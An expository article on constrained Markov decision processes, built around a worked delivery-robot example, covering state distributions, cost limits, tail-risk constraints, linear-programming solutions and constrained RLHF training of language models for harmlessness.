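# Constrained Markov decision processes and the problem of off-policy evaluation

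## Markov decision processes, returns and state distributions

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a decision maker that acts repeatedly in an environment whose responses are partly random. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s, and economists, ecologists and engineers have since adopted it. It is also the standard description of the task in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns from the results of its own actions. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs to an MDP, each with a limit on its expected total. Off-policy evaluation uses records of one way of acting to estimate how another would turn out.

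Constrained Markov decision processes (MDPs) and off-policy evaluation overlap when an agent must respect a limit while changing its behaviour. The new behaviour changes which situations the agent encounters, or how often it encounters them, but the available data come from the old behaviour. Stating this problem exactly requires only an ordinary MDP and a measure of how often the agent is in each situation.

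### The parts of the model

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe an MDP by five objects, to which the measure of performance adds a sixth, the discount factor:

- S, the set of states. A state describes the situation in which the agent has to choose.
- A, the set of actions.
- P(s′ | s, a), the transition probability: the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
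- R(s, a, s′), the reward, a number that the agent receives for that step.
- μ(s), the starting distribution: the chance that the process begins in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state, P(s′ | s, a), depends only on the current state s and action a. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the modeller decides what goes into a state. *Reinforcement Learning*, a draft textbook by Agarwal, Jiang and Kakade (2019), gives the example of a conversational agent whose state is the whole transcript so far. For a navigation task, the current location may be enough.

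A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Policies of this kind are stationary, meaning that they look only at the current state and ignore the time and the history. A deterministic policy is the special case that puts all the probability in each state on one action. Once the policy is fixed, chance does the rest. The process draws a first state from μ, the policy draws an action, the environment draws the next state, and so on. The resulting record τ = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …) is a trajectory, and its probability is a product:

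μ(s_0) · π(a_0 | s_0) · P(s_1 | s_0, a_0) · π(a_1 | s_1) · P(s_2 | s_1, a_1) · …

The factors π come from the agent, which normally knows them, but a learning agent usually does not know the factors μ and P, which come from the environment.

### A robot with two decisions

As an example, a delivery robot starts at a junction and makes at most two decisions. With probability 1 − p it takes the main road, earns a reward of 0, and the episode ends. With probability p it takes a shortcut, which earns no reward but leads to a second decision. On the shortcut, the robot drives slowly with probability 1 − q, for a reward of 1, or fast with probability q, for a reward of 3. The episode then ends. There is no discounting, and the environment is deterministic. Together, p and q completely describe the policy.

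Only three trajectories are possible.

| Trajectory | Probability | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 1 − p | 0 |
| Shortcut, slow | p(1 − q) | 1 |
| Shortcut, fast | pq | 3 |

The expected total reward is the sum of each reward times its probability:

J = (1 − p) · 0 + p(1 − q) · 1 + pq · 3 = p(1 + 2q)

To maximize reward alone, the robot should therefore set p = q = 1, which earns 3 every time. This policy is deterministic, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that every finite discounted MDP has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state. With a limit on a separate cost, there may be no such policy.

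The probability p that the robot reaches the shortcut state depends on the policy, while q affects only what happens once the robot is there. Suppose one policy has p = 0.2, another has p = 0.8, and both drive fast half of the time. A visit to the shortcut is worth 2 on average under either policy, but their expected totals J are 0.4 and 1.6 because the second policy reaches the shortcut four times as often.

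### Return, value and advantage

For a general MDP the expected total is the return of the policy:

J(π) = E[ Σ_{t≥0} γ^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

A policy's expected discounted return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t, averaged over all the trajectories the policy might produce. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. Discounting also keeps an endless sum finite. If no reward exceeds R_max, the return cannot exceed R_max/(1 − γ), and Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use this range throughout their error bounds. The same factor 1/(1 − γ) gives a rough planning horizon in steps, beyond which rewards hardly matter. It is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 200 at γ = 0.995, and Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, note that well-known experiments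 used these values.

Three further functions break the return down by state and action. The value function is the expected return from a given state onwards:

V^π(s) = E[ Σ_{t≥0} γ^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) | s_0 = s ]

The action-value function fixes the first action too, and lets the policy choose from the second step on:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ Σ_{t≥0} γ^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) | s_0 = s, a_0 = a ]

The advantage is the difference between them:

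A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

The advantage of an action measures how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Since V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the policy's own choices, the advantage averages to zero under the policy that defines it. If one action the policy uses has a positive advantage, another must have a negative one. The policy's expected return is the average of V^π(s) over the starting distribution.

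For the robot all of these are short expressions.

| State and action | Q | V | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, main road | 0 | p(1 + 2q) | −p(1 + 2q) |
| Junction, shortcut | 1 + 2q | p(1 + 2q) | (1 − p)(1 + 2q) |
| Shortcut, slow | 1 | 1 + 2q | −2q |
| Shortcut, fast | 3 | 1 + 2q | 2(1 − q) |

The second row shows that the value of an early action depends on how the robot acts later. Turning into the shortcut is worth 1 if the robot always drives slowly and 3 if it always drives fast. The last row shows that an action's advantage is relative to a policy. Driving fast earns 3 whatever the robot usually does, but its advantage shrinks as q grows and reaches zero at q = 1, because the robot then always drives fast.

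Papers scale these quantities differently, and the differences are easy to miss. Agarwal and colleagues multiply V and Q by 1 − γ, so rewards between 0 and 1 give values between 0 and 1. In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) apply the factor to the return but not to V. At γ = 0.99, a return of 50 on the scale used here is 0.5 on theirs, so a limit stated on one scale must be converted before it is used on the other.

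### How often a policy visits each state

The robot example suggests splitting the return into two parts, how often a policy visits each state and what it earns there. The discounted state distribution does this for any MDP:

d^π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_{t≥0} γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

Here P(s_t = s | π) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t when it follows π. The weights (1 − γ)γ^t add up to 1, so d^π is a probability distribution over states. If the process stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, d^π(s) is the probability that it is in state s when it stops. Early visits weigh more than late ones because the process is less likely to have stopped by then.

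To connect d^π with the return, write r_π(s) for the average reward of one step from state s, taken over the policy's actions and the environment's next states. The expected reward at step t is the sum over states of P(s_t = s | π) r_π(s). Put this into the definition of J and change the order of the two sums:

J(π) = Σ_{t≥0} γ^t Σ_s P(s_t = s | π) r_π(s) = Σ_s r_π(s) Σ_{t≥0} γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

The inner sum on the right is d^π(s)/(1 − γ), and so

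J(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_s d^π(s) r_π(s)

The return is the average reward under d^π divided by 1 − γ, a formula that does not involve time. Two policies with the same average reward r_π(s) in every state can have different returns because they visit the states with different frequencies. The robot's policies with p = 0.2 and p = 0.8 are an example.

The distribution d^π also satisfies an equation of its own, which does not mention rewards. Let P_π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) be the chance of moving from s to s′ in one step under the policy. To be in s′ at step t, for t ≥ 1, the agent must have been in some state s one step before:

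P(s_t = s′ | π) = Σ_s P(s_{t−1} = s | π) P_π(s′ | s)

Now split the definition of d^π(s′) into its first term and the rest. The first term, for t = 0, is (1 − γ)μ(s′). In the remaining terms, substitute the line above and take one factor γ out of the sum. What is left in front of P_π(s′ | s) is the definition of d^π(s) again, with the time index moved by one. The result is the flow equation:

d^π(s′) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ_s d^π(s) P_π(s′ | s)

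The weight on a state equals what the starting distribution puts there plus what flows in from other states. Liu and colleagues read the equation as a description of a modified process that follows the policy with probability γ at each step and otherwise restarts from μ. In the long run this process spends a share d^π(s) of its time in state s, and Dai and Gluzman prove the same fact with matrices. For a finite state space the flow equation is a set of linear equations, one for each state, and Achiam and colleagues give its solution in closed form:

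d^π = (1 − γ)(I − γP_π)^(−1) μ

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse mixes the policy's probabilities at every state with the transition probabilities of the environment. A change of policy in one state can therefore shift the weight on states far downstream, by amounts that nobody can compute from the policy alone.

Many authors use a distribution over state-action pairs instead of states. The pair (s, a) has frequency d^π(s)π(a | s). Cevher (2025), in lecture slides on reinforcement learning, defines this as the occupancy measure and uses it as the variable of a linear program. Jiang and Xie write d^π for this version, so the symbol can refer to either distribution.

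### Episodes that end

The robot's episode has no discounting, and the formulas with 1 − γ break down at γ = 1. It is instructive to see how. Give the robot a third state, "finished", which it never leaves and which earns nothing, and discount with some γ below 1. The flow equation then yields

d(junction) = 1 − γ, d(shortcut) = (1 − γ)γp, d(finished) = γ(1 − p(1 − γ))

and the return is γp(1 + 2q), because the reward for driving arrives one step after the start. As γ approaches 1, the return approaches p(1 + 2q), as it should. The distribution, however, degenerates: almost all of its weight moves to the finished state, the weight on the shortcut goes to zero, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) grows without bound to compensate. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.2 the shortcut carries about 0.2% of the weight.

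The remedy is to drop the averaging and count visits. Jiang and Xie use the same device of an absorbing state with zero reward to replace the infinite sum by a sum over H steps, where H is the longest possible episode. Without discounting, the expected number of visits to a state is

n^π(s) = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} P(s_t = s | π)

and the return is Σ_s n^π(s) r_π(s), with no factor in front. The flow equation becomes n^π(s′) = μ(s′) + Σ_s n^π(s) P_π(s′ | s) for every state other than the finished one. For the robot H is 2. It visits the junction once and the shortcut p times on average, and it earns on average 0 in the first and 1 + 2q in the second, which gives p(1 + 2q) again.

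Another convention for tasks that never end is to use the long-run average reward per step. Dai and Gluzman show that (1 − γ)J(π) approaches this average as γ goes to 1. The average would be useless for the robot because every policy ends up in the finished state and averages zero.

### On-policy and off-policy data

If the environment is known, all of these quantities can be computed. A learning agent has trajectories instead, and what it can conclude from them depends on which policy produced them.

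Data are on-policy when they come from the policy under study and off-policy when they come from a different one. In on-policy data, states occur as often as the policy visits them, and the average of the observed returns estimates J. Jiang and Xie define off-policy evaluation as estimating the return of a target policy, here π′, from trajectories of a behaviour policy π. (Liu and colleagues swap the letters.) It is needed where trying the new policy would be costly or dangerous. Liu and colleagues give medical treatment and education as examples, and Jiang and Xie add that in such fields an accurate simulator is hard to build because patients or students are part of the environment.

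Whether data is on-policy or off-policy depends on both the data and the policy being evaluated. A log of the robot's deliveries is on-policy for the policy the robot followed at the time and off-policy for any policy with a different p or q. An agent that learns by trial and error therefore faces the off-policy problem at every update, because its most recent trajectories come from the policy it is about to replace. If the log holds 1,000 episodes with p = 0.2, about 200 of them include a choice of speed, whereas about 800 would with p = 0.8.

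## Adding cost functions and limits

Driving fast on the shortcut earns the robot the most reward, but it may also endanger people on the path. A designer could lower the reward for driving fast until the robot behaves acceptably. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) instead keeps the reward unchanged, represents the danger as a separate cost, and limits the expected total of that cost.

### The constrained problem

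A CMDP is an MDP with m cost functions C_1, …, C_m and m limits b_1, …, b_m. A cost function has the same form as the reward: C_i(s, a, s′) is the cost of one step. The expected discounted total of a cost is the policy's cost return:

J_{C_i}(π) = E[ Σ_{t≥0} γ^t C_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

A policy is feasible if every one of its cost returns is within its limit. The feasible set is

Π_C = { π : J_{C_i}(π) ≤ b_i for i = 1, …, m }

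and the problem is to maximise J(π) over the policies in Π_C. Achiam and colleagues define the problem this way, except that they write d_i for the limits. They search only among stationary policies, because under mild technical conditions some stationary policy is optimal. A requirement to keep a quantity above some level fits the same form with the signs reversed. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, trains language models this way, maximising one objective while holding the others above chosen thresholds.

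A cost return is defined in the same way as a return, so each cost has its own value function, action-value function and advantage, written V_C, Q_C and A_C. The formula that expresses a return in terms of visits and rewards also holds for costs, so whether a policy is feasible depends on how often it visits the costly states.

For the robot, let driving fast on the shortcut have a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0. An episode then has a total cost of 1 with probability pq and 0 otherwise, so J_C = pq. Let the limit be b = 0.1. The policy with p = 0.2 and q = 0.5 has a cost return of 0.1, so it is feasible. With p = 0.8 and the same q, the cost return is 0.4, four times the limit, although the robot behaves the same way once it is on the shortcut.

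Gan and Mandal (2026) note in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that limits on expected total cost have a long history in stochastic control and operations research. Typical examples are an energy budget or a target for service failures. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) reviewed the theory and is still the usual reference. Linear programming finds an optimal policy for a finite CMDP with known transition probabilities, but this method does not extend to a robot with many continuous joint angles and speeds. Uchibe and Doya proposed a gradient method for such cases in 2007. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues brought CMDPs into deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network, and trained simulated walking robots under cost limits.

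### Discounted totals, episode totals and averages

A limit of 25 can mean very different things depending on how the costs are added up. Some papers limit the discounted total, others the plain total over an episode, and others the long-run average per step. Agnihotri writes the average version as

limsup_{T→∞} (1/T) E[ Σ_{t=1}^{T} C_i(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ b_i

where the limsup covers policies whose running average never settles. He considers the average better suited to systems that run for a long time.

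If the expected cost is the same at every step, conversion is easy. A cost of c per step gives cH over an episode of H steps and c/(1 − γ) as an endless discounted sum, so that

b_average = b_episode / H = (1 − γ) b_discounted

A cost limit of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps becomes an average limit of 0.025 per step, or a discounted limit of 2.5 at γ = 0.99.

When costs are uneven, the conversion can be badly wrong. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 1 in each of the first 25 steps and nothing afterwards. Its discounted total is 22.2, almost nine times the converted limit. If the same costs fall in the last 25 steps, the discounted total is about 0.001, although the episode total is still 25. With non-negative costs, discounting never increases the total, so a policy that meets an episode limit of 25 also meets a discounted limit of 25. The reverse does not hold, because a discounted limit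 barely constrains late costs. At γ = 0.99, a cost at step 999 counts for about 1/23,000 of its size.

The robot can incur a cost only at its second decision, so a discounted limit of 0.1γ is equivalent to the episode limit of 0.1. No limit on the average cost per decision is equivalent to the episode limit, because the length of the robot's episodes depends on its policy. If the robot starts a new delivery after finishing each one, it makes 1 + p decisions per delivery and its average cost per decision is pq/(1 + p). The policies (p = 0.2, q = 0.5) and (p = 1, q = 0.1) both cost 0.1 per delivery, but the first averages 0.083 per decision and the second 0.05.

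### Why the best policy may have to randomise

The robot has only three distinct ways to act without randomness.

| Policy | p | q | J | J_C | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0 | any | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Shortcut, always slow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Shortcut, always fast | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | no |
| Shortcut, fast one time in ten | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | yes |

The best feasible deterministic policy has a return of 1.0. The randomised policy in the last row has a return of 1.2, the highest of any feasible policy. The return is J = p(1 + 2q) = p + 2pq = p + 2J_C. Since p cannot exceed 1 and J_C cannot exceed 0.1, J cannot exceed 1.2.

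We can see why this holds more generally by plotting each policy with its cost return on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis. The deterministic policies are the points (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 3), and the randomised policies fill the triangle between them. Without a limit, the highest point is a corner, which is a deterministic policy. The limit cuts the triangle along the vertical line J_C = 0.1, and the highest remaining point lies partway along the side from "always slow" to "always fast". Larger finite problems have many more corners but the same geometry. They have finitely many deterministic policies, so it would be a coincidence if one had a cost return exactly equal to the limit. Randomising lets the robot use the rest of the allowed cost. With a single limit, it never needs to randomise in more than one state.

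A designer might still object to the policy. One delivery in ten goes fast, and nothing about that delivery justifies it.

### One budget for all states

In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be optimal from every starting state. This no longer holds with a limit, because the limit applies to an average over the starting distribution. Suppose customers cancel some deliveries before the robot moves, so that only a fraction f of episodes begin at the junction and the rest end immediately with no reward and no cost. The cost return becomes fpq. With p = 1, the robot may now drive fast with probability up to 0.1/f. That is one time in ten if there are no cancellations, one time in five if half of the deliveries are cancelled, and always if f is 0.1 or less. The shortcut is unchanged, but the cancelled deliveries incur no cost, which leaves more of the budget for the others.

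For the same reason, choosing the best action separately in each state does not work. The usual method for an ordinary MDP works backwards, choosing the last action first and then using its value to choose the one before. Driving fast gives the highest reward on the shortcut, so this method would set q = 1. To stay within the limit, the robot must then avoid the shortcut nine times out of ten, and with p = 0.1 its return is only 0.3. Choosing the last action to minimize cost instead gives q = 0 and a return of 1.0. The right value of q depends on p, since the limit requires q ≤ 0.1/p, and p describes a choice the robot has already made when it reaches the shortcut. Subtracting the cost, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, from the reward can make the states separable again.

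### What a limit on the average permits

Under the best policy, nine in ten deliveries have a cost of 0 and one in ten has a cost of 1, which is ten times the limit of 0.1. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that an optimal policy may behave catastrophically on rare occasions and over-cautiously the rest of the time. They trained an agent under an expected-cost limit on a car-navigation task from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. Its mean cost was slightly below the limit, but many episodes exceeded the limit, some with more than twice the allowed cost.

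Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, consider a cost that is slightly above some unacceptable level τ with probability α, and zero otherwise. Its mean stays within a limit b as long as ατ is less than b, so a limit on the mean allows violations of size τ with any probability below b/τ. If costs are non-negative, Markov's inequality guarantees that the probability of reaching τ is at most b/τ. The robot's limit of 0.1 therefore allows a cost of 1 in up to 10% of deliveries, or a cost of 100 in up to 0.1% of them. If costs can be negative, this guarantee no longer holds, because negative costs in some episodes can offset very large costs in others.

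The limit also applies only from the start of an episode. With p = 0.1 and q = 1, the robot meets the limit at the junction, but once it turns into the shortcut it is certain to incur a cost of 1. Gan and Mandal argue that this is the wrong guarantee for a robot that has just reached a narrow passage full of people, because what matters then is the risk from that point on.

The definition constrains only the policy an agent ends up with, not the policies it tries while learning. A robot that experiments with p = 1 and q = 0.5 for 1,000 deliveries incurs about 500 units of cost, whereas a feasible policy would have incurred at most about 100. Achiam and colleagues give the example of an industrial arm that may damage the plant or hurt workers during training.

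### Stricter kinds of limit

Other kinds of limit close some of these gaps. Write X for the total cost of one episode.

A chance constraint limits the probability that the cost X exceeds a budget B: P(X > B) ≤ α. A tail-risk limit applies to an average that gives more weight to costly outcomes. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of such averages, the spectral risk measures, in which an outcome's weight never falls as its cost rises. Equal weights give the ordinary mean. Spreading all the weight evenly over the worst 5% of outcomes gives the 5% conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean cost of those outcomes.

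Limits can also apply at every step. The strictest version bounds the cost of each step, or the running total, with certainty. Gan and Mandal instead bound the expected remaining cost after every history that can occur. A zero-cost constraint allows no cost at all. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this constraint and assigns a cost of 1 to every unsafe state and 0 to every other state.

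| Limit | Condition for the robot | Best return |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.1 | pq ≤ 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Probability of any cost at most 0.05 | pq ≤ 0.05 | 1.1 |
| Mean cost of the worst 5% of deliveries at most 0.1 | pq ≤ 0.005 | 1.01 |
| Expected remaining cost at most 0.1 after every history | q ≤ 0.1 if p > 0 | 1.2 |
| Step cost or running total never above 0.1 | pq = 0 | 1.0 |
| Zero cost | pq = 0 | 1.0 |

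Because the robot's cost is either 0 or 1, the probability of a cost equals the expected cost, and a chance constraint with α = 0.1 would change nothing. The two constraints have different effects when violations differ in size. If driving fast cost 100, the expected-cost limit would reduce q to 0.001, while the chance constraint would still permit 0.05. The CVaR limit depends on both the frequency and the size of violations. At q = 0.1, every delivery in the worst 5% costs 1, so to bring that average down to 0.1 the robot can drive fast in at most 0.5% of deliveries.

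The limit on remaining cost keeps the best policy but excludes some that were feasible before, such as p = 0.1 with q = 1. In larger problems, it can make stationary policies worse than policies with memory. Gan and Mandal give an example with two equally likely starting states that both lead to a third, where one action earns 1 and costs 1. The remaining cost may be at most 0 from the first starting state and at most 1 from the second. A stationary policy must behave the same way in the third state regardless of the starting state, so it can never take the action and earns nothing. A policy with memory can take the action only after the second starting state, and earns γ/2 on average. Gan and Mandal also prove that finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy is NP-hard, but they give an algorithm that finds an optimal policy with memory in polynomial time, up to small errors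 in the return and the limits.

Memory also matters for limits on the spread of X, because how much more cost the agent can incur depends on how much it has already incurred. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore add a running total to the state and limit the expected amount by which X exceeds the budget. Their agent takes the budget as an input, so users can change the budget without retraining the agent. They report higher returns than every baseline on sixteen navigation tasks, and results at least as good on six speed tasks. They also observe that earlier methods with stricter limits had often scored better even on benchmarks that measure only expected cost.

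A zero-cost constraint can rule out states that are harmless in themselves. Xue and colleagues describe a robot that has not yet hit an obstacle but is moving too fast to stop in time. If the shortcut were so steep that the delivery robot could not drive slowly on it, the constraint would rule out the shortcut too, and the robot would have to take the main road every time, for a return of 0.

Checking these limits also requires different knowledge about a new policy. To check pq ≤ 0.1, one must know how often the policy reaches the shortcut. To check for zero cost, it is enough to know whether the policy ever reaches the shortcut and what it does there. An old log sometimes has enough data to check the zero-cost limit but not the 0.1 limit.

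### Separate costs or one combined reward

A fixed penalty can't always replace a limit on cost. Subtracting ν from the reward for each unit of cost turns the robot's problem back into an ordinary MDP. On the shortcut, driving fast is then worth 3 − ν and driving slowly is worth 1. The robot always drives fast if ν is below 2 and never does if ν is above 2. At ν = 2, all values of q are equally good, so no fixed penalty singles out the policy with q = 0.1.

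Limits are also practical because they come in units that people can discuss, such as fast runs per delivery, and they keep their meaning when someone rescales the reward. A penalty would need a new value each time. Achiam and colleagues argue that limits are convenient, especially for machines that work near people, because it can be easier to state what must not happen than to find a reward that produces the right behaviour.

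Somebody still has to choose the costs and the limits. For the robot, the best return under a limit b is 1 + 2b, as long as b is at most 1. This formula can be used to calculate how much return a stricter limit gives up, but a person has to decide whether 0.1 is an acceptable rate of fast driving. Xue and colleagues automate part of the choice by having a language model write the cost function from a plain-language description of the danger. They then test the function against up to 100 known unsafe examples, all of which it should flag, and check that the share of safe examples it flags falls within a set range. A person still writes the description and sets the range. If the description leaves out a danger and none of the unsafe examples shows it, the cost function can miss it too.

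### Language models under a cost limit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher. In MDP terms, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next piece of text. A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when a user asks for something dangerous.

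Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two and treated harm as a cost with a limit. Their annotators marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and ranked responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness independently. From the harm labels they trained a cost model C(y, x), which scores a response y to a prompt x. Its loss has two parts. For a pair in which y_w is more harmful than y_l, the first part is

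−log σ(C(y_w, x) − C(y_l, x))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For each single response, with s = +1 if annotators found it harmful and s = −1 if not, the second part is

−log σ(s · C(y, x))

The first part ranks responses by harm. The second sets the zero point, so that harmful responses should score above 0 and harmless ones below it.

Dai and colleagues originally aimed for C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every response. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they instead limited the expected cost over prompts and responses to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and between rounds they collected new annotations and looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers. On their own evaluation prompts, the share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the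 final model more helpful. They also trained models with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. The extreme penalties sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness to the other, and GPT-4 judged even the models with moderate penalties of 1 and 2 to be worse than the model trained with the limit. The experiments covered only single answers, not longer conversations.

An average can hide serious harm especially easily here, because the cost model's scores can be negative. Nine responses with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +15 average −3, which meets the limit although one response in ten is seriously harmful. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same objection. Adding innocent prompts to the training set also lowers the average cost and leaves room for more harm on the other prompts, much as the cancelled deliveries let the robot drive faster.

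Several successors kept the limit on mean cost but changed how training enforces it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains against a pessimistic version of the limit, then tests the finished model with an upper confidence bound on its cost. This guards against a lucky sample, but a model with a low average cost can still give rare, severely harmful responses. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends constrained training to models that also process images, and reports gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes the expense of training a reward model, a cost model and a language model.

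Chittepu and colleagues replace the average cost with a rank-by-rank comparison. Their method, RAD, sorts the costs of responses from the new model and from a reference model, then adds up the differences at ranks where the new model's cost is lower. This sum must reach a set amount. Giving more weight to the costliest ranks turns the comparison into a tail-risk limit. However, the sum ignores ranks where the new model's cost is higher, so large improvements among low-cost responses could satisfy the requirement while the costliest responses get worse. The proof of lower risk holds only when no such ranks remain, which Chittepu and colleagues expect near the end of training.

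Their experiments used a model with 3 billion parameters and three random seeds. The cost model used in training judged 93% of Safe RLHF's responses safe, against 55% for the reference model. RAD reached 97% with the weights of CVaR, but 92% with equal weights and 88% with all the weight near a single rank. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini chose the less harmful of two responses to adversarial prompts from HarmBench. The CVaR version won 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 24.9% and tied the rest. The win and loss rates varied by 6 to 8 points between seeds. A different weighting, which rises exponentially with rank, did better, winning 28.0% and losing 19.9%. Weighting the tail seems to improve safety a little, though the CVaR version was somewhat less helpful.

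Other methods from 2026 allow the limit to be chosen when the model is used. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* trains one model for a range of risk levels, and users pick the level when they run it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

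Researchers have also studied violations during training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that developers deploy the last model that training produces, which existing guarantees often do not cover. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets a stricter requirement that every model that generates responses during training must meet all the limits, including those used only to explore.

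Entesari and Fazlyab apply a chance constraint to ordinary fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. They take 5,000 prompts with known safe answers and measure how much the log-likelihood of each answer drops. At most 5% of the answers may drop by more than 0.1. Counting violations gives no usable gradient, so they replace the count with a smoother function that is never smaller. With the settings in their main experiments, this function is ten times the drop, or zero if there is no drop. Training therefore limits the average drop to 0.005, counting increases as zero, and the 5% limit follows from Markov's inequality. They report better results than existing defences on three models, even when half of the fine-tuning data was harmful. Because the prompts and answers are fixed, the limit can be checked without generating responses from the new model, but it covers only the likelihood of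 those answers and not what the model would write instead.

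## Solving the problem with linear programs and Lagrange multipliers

An engineer who knows the transition probabilities, rewards and costs of a finite CMDP can write it as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. A learning agent doesn't know these quantities. Most learning methods replace each limit with a penalty per unit of cost, called the Lagrange multiplier, and adjust it during training. The right multiplier is fairly easy to find, but a policy that is optimal for that multiplier can still exceed the limit.

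### A linear program over visits

The problem is awkward to solve in terms of p and q because the robot's cost return is their product, pq. The policies (p = 0.2, q = 0.5) and (p = 1, q = 0.1) both cost 0.1, but the policy halfway between them (p = 0.6, q = 0.3) costs 0.18, which exceeds the limit. The set of feasible policies is therefore not convex, since a convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its members. In such problems, search methods can stop at a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best.

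Occupancy measures remove the product. Let x(s, a) be the discounted frequency of the state-action pair (s, a), and write r(s, a) and c_i(s, a) for the expected reward and cost of one step. The problem becomes

maximise (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

Σ_a x(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′

(1/(1 − γ)) Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) c_i(s, a) ≤ b_i for every cost i

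x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair

The equality is the flow equation again, with the weight on each state split among its actions. It excludes frequencies that no policy could produce, such as many visits to the shortcut but few turns into it. Every line is linear in x. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* (updated in 2026) point out that this form makes limits easy to add, since each is one extra inequality.

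To turn a solution into a policy, divide each pair's frequency by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_{a′} x(s, a′)

In a state with no visits, the policy can choose any action. Its occupancy measure is x, because substituting x(s, a) = d(s)π(a | s) into the equality gives the flow equation for π, whose only solution is d^π.

The robot's episodes end, so its variables are expected visits without discounting:

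maximise x_slow + 3x_fast

subject to x_main + x_short = 1, x_slow + x_fast = x_short, x_fast ≤ 0.1, and no variable below 0

The product pq is now the single variable x_fast. By the second equation, the objective equals x_short + 2x_fast, which cannot exceed 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. The solution x_main = 0, x_short = 1, x_slow = 0.9, x_fast = 0.1 reaches this bound. Dividing gives p = 1/1 = 1 and q = 0.1/1 = 0.1, which is the best policy found earlier.

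Averaging the visits of two policies also averages their returns. For the two policies from the start of this section, the averages are x_short = 0.6 and x_fast = 0.1, which are the visits of the policy with p = 0.6 and q = 1/6. This policy has a cost of 0.1 and a return of 0.8, halfway between the two policies' returns of 0.4 and 1.2. The robot would get the same averages by tossing a coin before each delivery to decide which of the two policies to follow.

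The linear program has one variable for every state-action pair and one equation for every state. A robot arm with ten joints, each in one of ten positions, has ten billion states. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) describes linear programs as hard to solve even for fairly small state-action spaces. Its algorithm alternates between solving an MDP without the limits and projecting onto the limits. If no policy meets the limits, the algorithm detects this and returns a policy that violates them as little as possible. It still requires a finite model with known transition probabilities.

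### How little randomness is enough

A linear program over a bounded region always has an optimal solution at a corner. With S states and K limits, the program has S equations and K inequalities, so at most S + K variables are positive at a corner. Every visited state has at least one positive variable, for the action taken there. If the policy visits all S states, at most K positive variables are left over, and each allows one extra action in some state. The same result holds when some states are unvisited, because their variables are all zero and their equations can be dropped. The robot's program has two equations and one limit, and its solution has three positive variables. The policy therefore has one extra action, which is to go fast as well as slow on the shortcut.

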